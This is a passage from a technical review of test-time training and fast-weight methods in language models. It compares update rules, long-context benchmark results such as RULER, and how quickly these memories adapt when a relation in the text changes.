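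These benchmarks all keep the correct labels the same, so good results on them don't show that a network can follow a changed dependency between input and label.

### When the next observation serves as the label

After predicting the next token of a document, a language model reads the actual token, just as a forecaster soon observes the value it tried to predict. The model therefore receives targets without human labelling. If a relation between earlier and later tokens reverses, the prediction errors reveal it.

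Test-time training uses these targets to update part of the network while it reads. Researchers call the updated parameters fast weights and the trained parameters that stay fixed slow weights. The basic loop has two steps:

1. **Apply.** Use the current fast weights W_(i−1) to process the next piece of the sequence.
2. **Update.** Change them to reduce a loss on that piece: W_i = W_(i−1) − η∇L_i(W_(i−1)), where ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate.

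The order matters, because updating on a token before predicting it would leak the answer, as in the flawed evaluations of FSNet.

TTT-E2E, the method of Tandon and colleagues, uses the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It updates after every batch of about 1,000 tokens and changes only MLPs, the small networks that follow the attention layers in a transformer's blocks. In the last quarter of the blocks, one MLP is updated and a second stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in training. The attention layers also stay fixed and cover only about the last 8,000 tokens, so older text can influence a prediction only through the updated MLPs or through features computed from earlier text.

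Ordinary training optimizes weights for use without further updates, whereas TTT-E2E trains the starting weights to give a low loss while they are being updated during use. This requires differentiating through the updates. In a small experiment on networks without attention, updating during use helped only slightly after ordinary training, but with starting weights trained for the updates, the network did almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

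The next token is an independent target only when the model reads text it did not generate. When TTT-E2E generates text, it also updates on its own tokens, so its mistakes can become training targets, much as they do in Tent. Tandon and colleagues tested this only by having their models continue book passages for about 8,000 tokens. Another language model assigned these continuations higher probability than those of a transformer with full attention. This is little evidence of stability over millions of tokens.

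### What to store after each token

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add fast weights to language models that already exist. For a token with features h, the MLP in these models computes

z = φ(W_gate h) ∘ (W_up h), output = W_down z

where φ is a nonlinear function and ∘ multiplies matching entries. In-Place TTT keeps W_gate and W_up fixed and uses W_down as the fast weights. It splits the text into chunks, with 512 or 1,024 tokens working best. Each chunk passes through the current W_down, which then changes by

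W_down ← W_down + η Σ v_t z_tᵀ

The sum covers the tokens in the chunk, and v_t is a target that should help predict what follows token t. At the end of a document, W_down returns to its original value.

Earlier methods usually derived the target v_t from token t. Suppose a document says that a parcel is in locker 52 and later mentions the locker again. Storing "52" under "locker" helps predict the number, but storing "locker" under "locker" doesn't. Feng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer block where different tokens have almost unrelated features, a next-token target raises the score of the correct continuation, while a current-token target has practically no effect on it. The actual system learns a mixture of nearby tokens, including later ones, as its target.

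*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) instead uses the model's own internal features at the next position as the target. Those features depend on all the text up to that point, not just one word. In a controlled comparison, this target beat mixtures over five neighbouring tokens by at least five points at every text length tested.

### How much the updates help with long texts

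Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open language model, the same additional training, one with In-Place TTT and one without. They then tested both on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that involve finding information in long texts:

| Text length (tokens) | Without In-Place TTT (%) | With In-Place TTT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 8k | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| 16k | 92.1 | 92.7 |
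| 32k | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64k | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128k | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256k | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The gain peaked at 64k tokens and was half as large at 128k and 256k, although Feng and colleagues describe a widening advantage. Two other models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64k.

Later papers found less benefit. Ouyang and colleagues report that In-Place TTT did not improve on the released models on RULER when it used the same data, compute and chunk size as their own method. This does not necessarily contradict the table. Their averages covered 4k to 32k tokens, where the gain in the table averages only about half a point, and they compared In-Place TTT with the released models instead of copies given the same extra training. Their own method scored 2.9 to 4.1 points higher than four released models, but this gain includes any benefit from the extra training.

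In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that In-Place TTT raised accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6% on LongMemEval-S, a test of chat assistants' long-term memory. They suspected that irrelevant text was obscuring the relevant parts, so they tested this using records of where each answer was. Making larger updates from the chunks with the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, while making larger updates from the other chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. Their remedy scales each update by how strongly the chunk's internal features predict the words of the user's question. It helped on both benchmarks they tried, but the question must be available before the system can select what to store.

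In models with 3 billion parameters reading 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a lower average prediction loss than full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But most of its advantage in loss came from early tokens, and some of it appeared before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt them to the text after that.

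It did far worse at finding one specific detail in a long text:

| Text length (tokens) | Share inside the attention window | Attention window only | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16k | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32k | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64k | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128k | 6.25% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E found the detail about as often as expected if it succeeded only when the detail was still inside the attention window, so its fast weights seem to have added nothing in this test. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which keeps what generally helps predict the text and drops details that look irrelevant. Such a memory might still retain a relation that many examples support, but the experiment didn't test this.

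### Replacing an old relation

The scores above don't measure how quickly fast weights give up a relation that no longer holds, which is different from remembering more of a text. The difficulty in RULER is finding information, and the average score on LongMemEval-S doesn't separate facts that changed during a conversation from those that stayed the same.

The update rule of In-Place TTT suggests that its fast weights may be slow to follow a changed dependency. It adds v_t z_tᵀ without subtracting what W_down already predicts, and nothing fades until the end of the document. In the earlier example of a reversing slope, an additive memory needed 101 new examples before its estimate changed sign. An update that corrects the current error, W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ with key k and value v, needs only 7 if η is 0.1. However, additive updates let a computer process many chunks at once. The attention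 layers in a model with In-Place TTT can also still identify which statement came last, so the whole model may adapt better than its fast weights alone.

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, combine correction with forgetting:

S ← (1 − ηλ)S + ηx(v − Sᵀx)ᵀ, where η = β/(‖x‖² + λ + ε)

S is the matrix of fast weights, x is the key from the previous token and v is the value from the newest one, so each update is a small regression of the newest token on the one before it. β sets how much of the error to correct, λ controls forgetting, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without forgetting, this is a normalised form of least mean squares. Dividing by ‖x‖², the squared size of the input, prevents large inputs from causing excessive corrections. In some versions the network computes λ and β from the context, so the slow weights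 could in principle learn to speed up forgetting when the text signals a change.

The tests used small language models with about 130 million parameters. On held-out web text, the correcting rule had a perplexity of 17.10 (lower is better), compared with 17.40 for the additive version and 17.38 for an ordinary transformer. It also beat the additive version on two other collections of text, but Gated DeltaNet, an existing method with correction and forgetting, beat both. In another experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 32 digits and were then tested on longer ones. The paper reports that its methods improved performance on the longer sums, but the rules of addition are the same for any number of digits, so this experiment did not test whether the models could follow a changing dependency.

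A direct test would reverse a relation partway through a text, as Dudley and colleagues did with regression examples, and count the tokens until the predictions recovered. Fast weights that update in chunks of 1,000 tokens can't respond until the first chunk containing the new relation is complete, so the attention layers have to handle the change until then.

### Internal state or weights?

Whether a network with fast weights has fixed weights depends partly on how one describes it. Tandon and colleagues point out that a layer with fast weights is also a recurrent layer whose internal state is W. In the notation f(x, h; w), the fast weights are then part of h, while w contains the slow weights, the starting value of W and the learning rate, none of which change during use. Linear attention's running total S can likewise be described as internal state or as a weight matrix that starts at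 zero and takes one additive learning step per token, and the calculation is the same either way. Tent's γ and β could also count as internal state, because the program that updates them never changes.

How long the changes last matters more in practice. In-Place TTT discards them at the end of each document, and Ouyang and colleagues restore the original weights after each answer, so nothing from one user's text affects the next user. Tent keeps its changes from one batch to the next, so their errors carry over too. Keeping changes can help when the inputs form one continuous experience. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot that adapted to its video stream and improved much more without resets.

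A larger state can also hold more of the past. A version of TTT-E2E with 760 million parameters has 88 million fast weights, about five times as many as an intermediate design that spread smaller sets of fast weights over all the layers. When too few layers were updated, the model could not benefit from longer texts the way full attention does.
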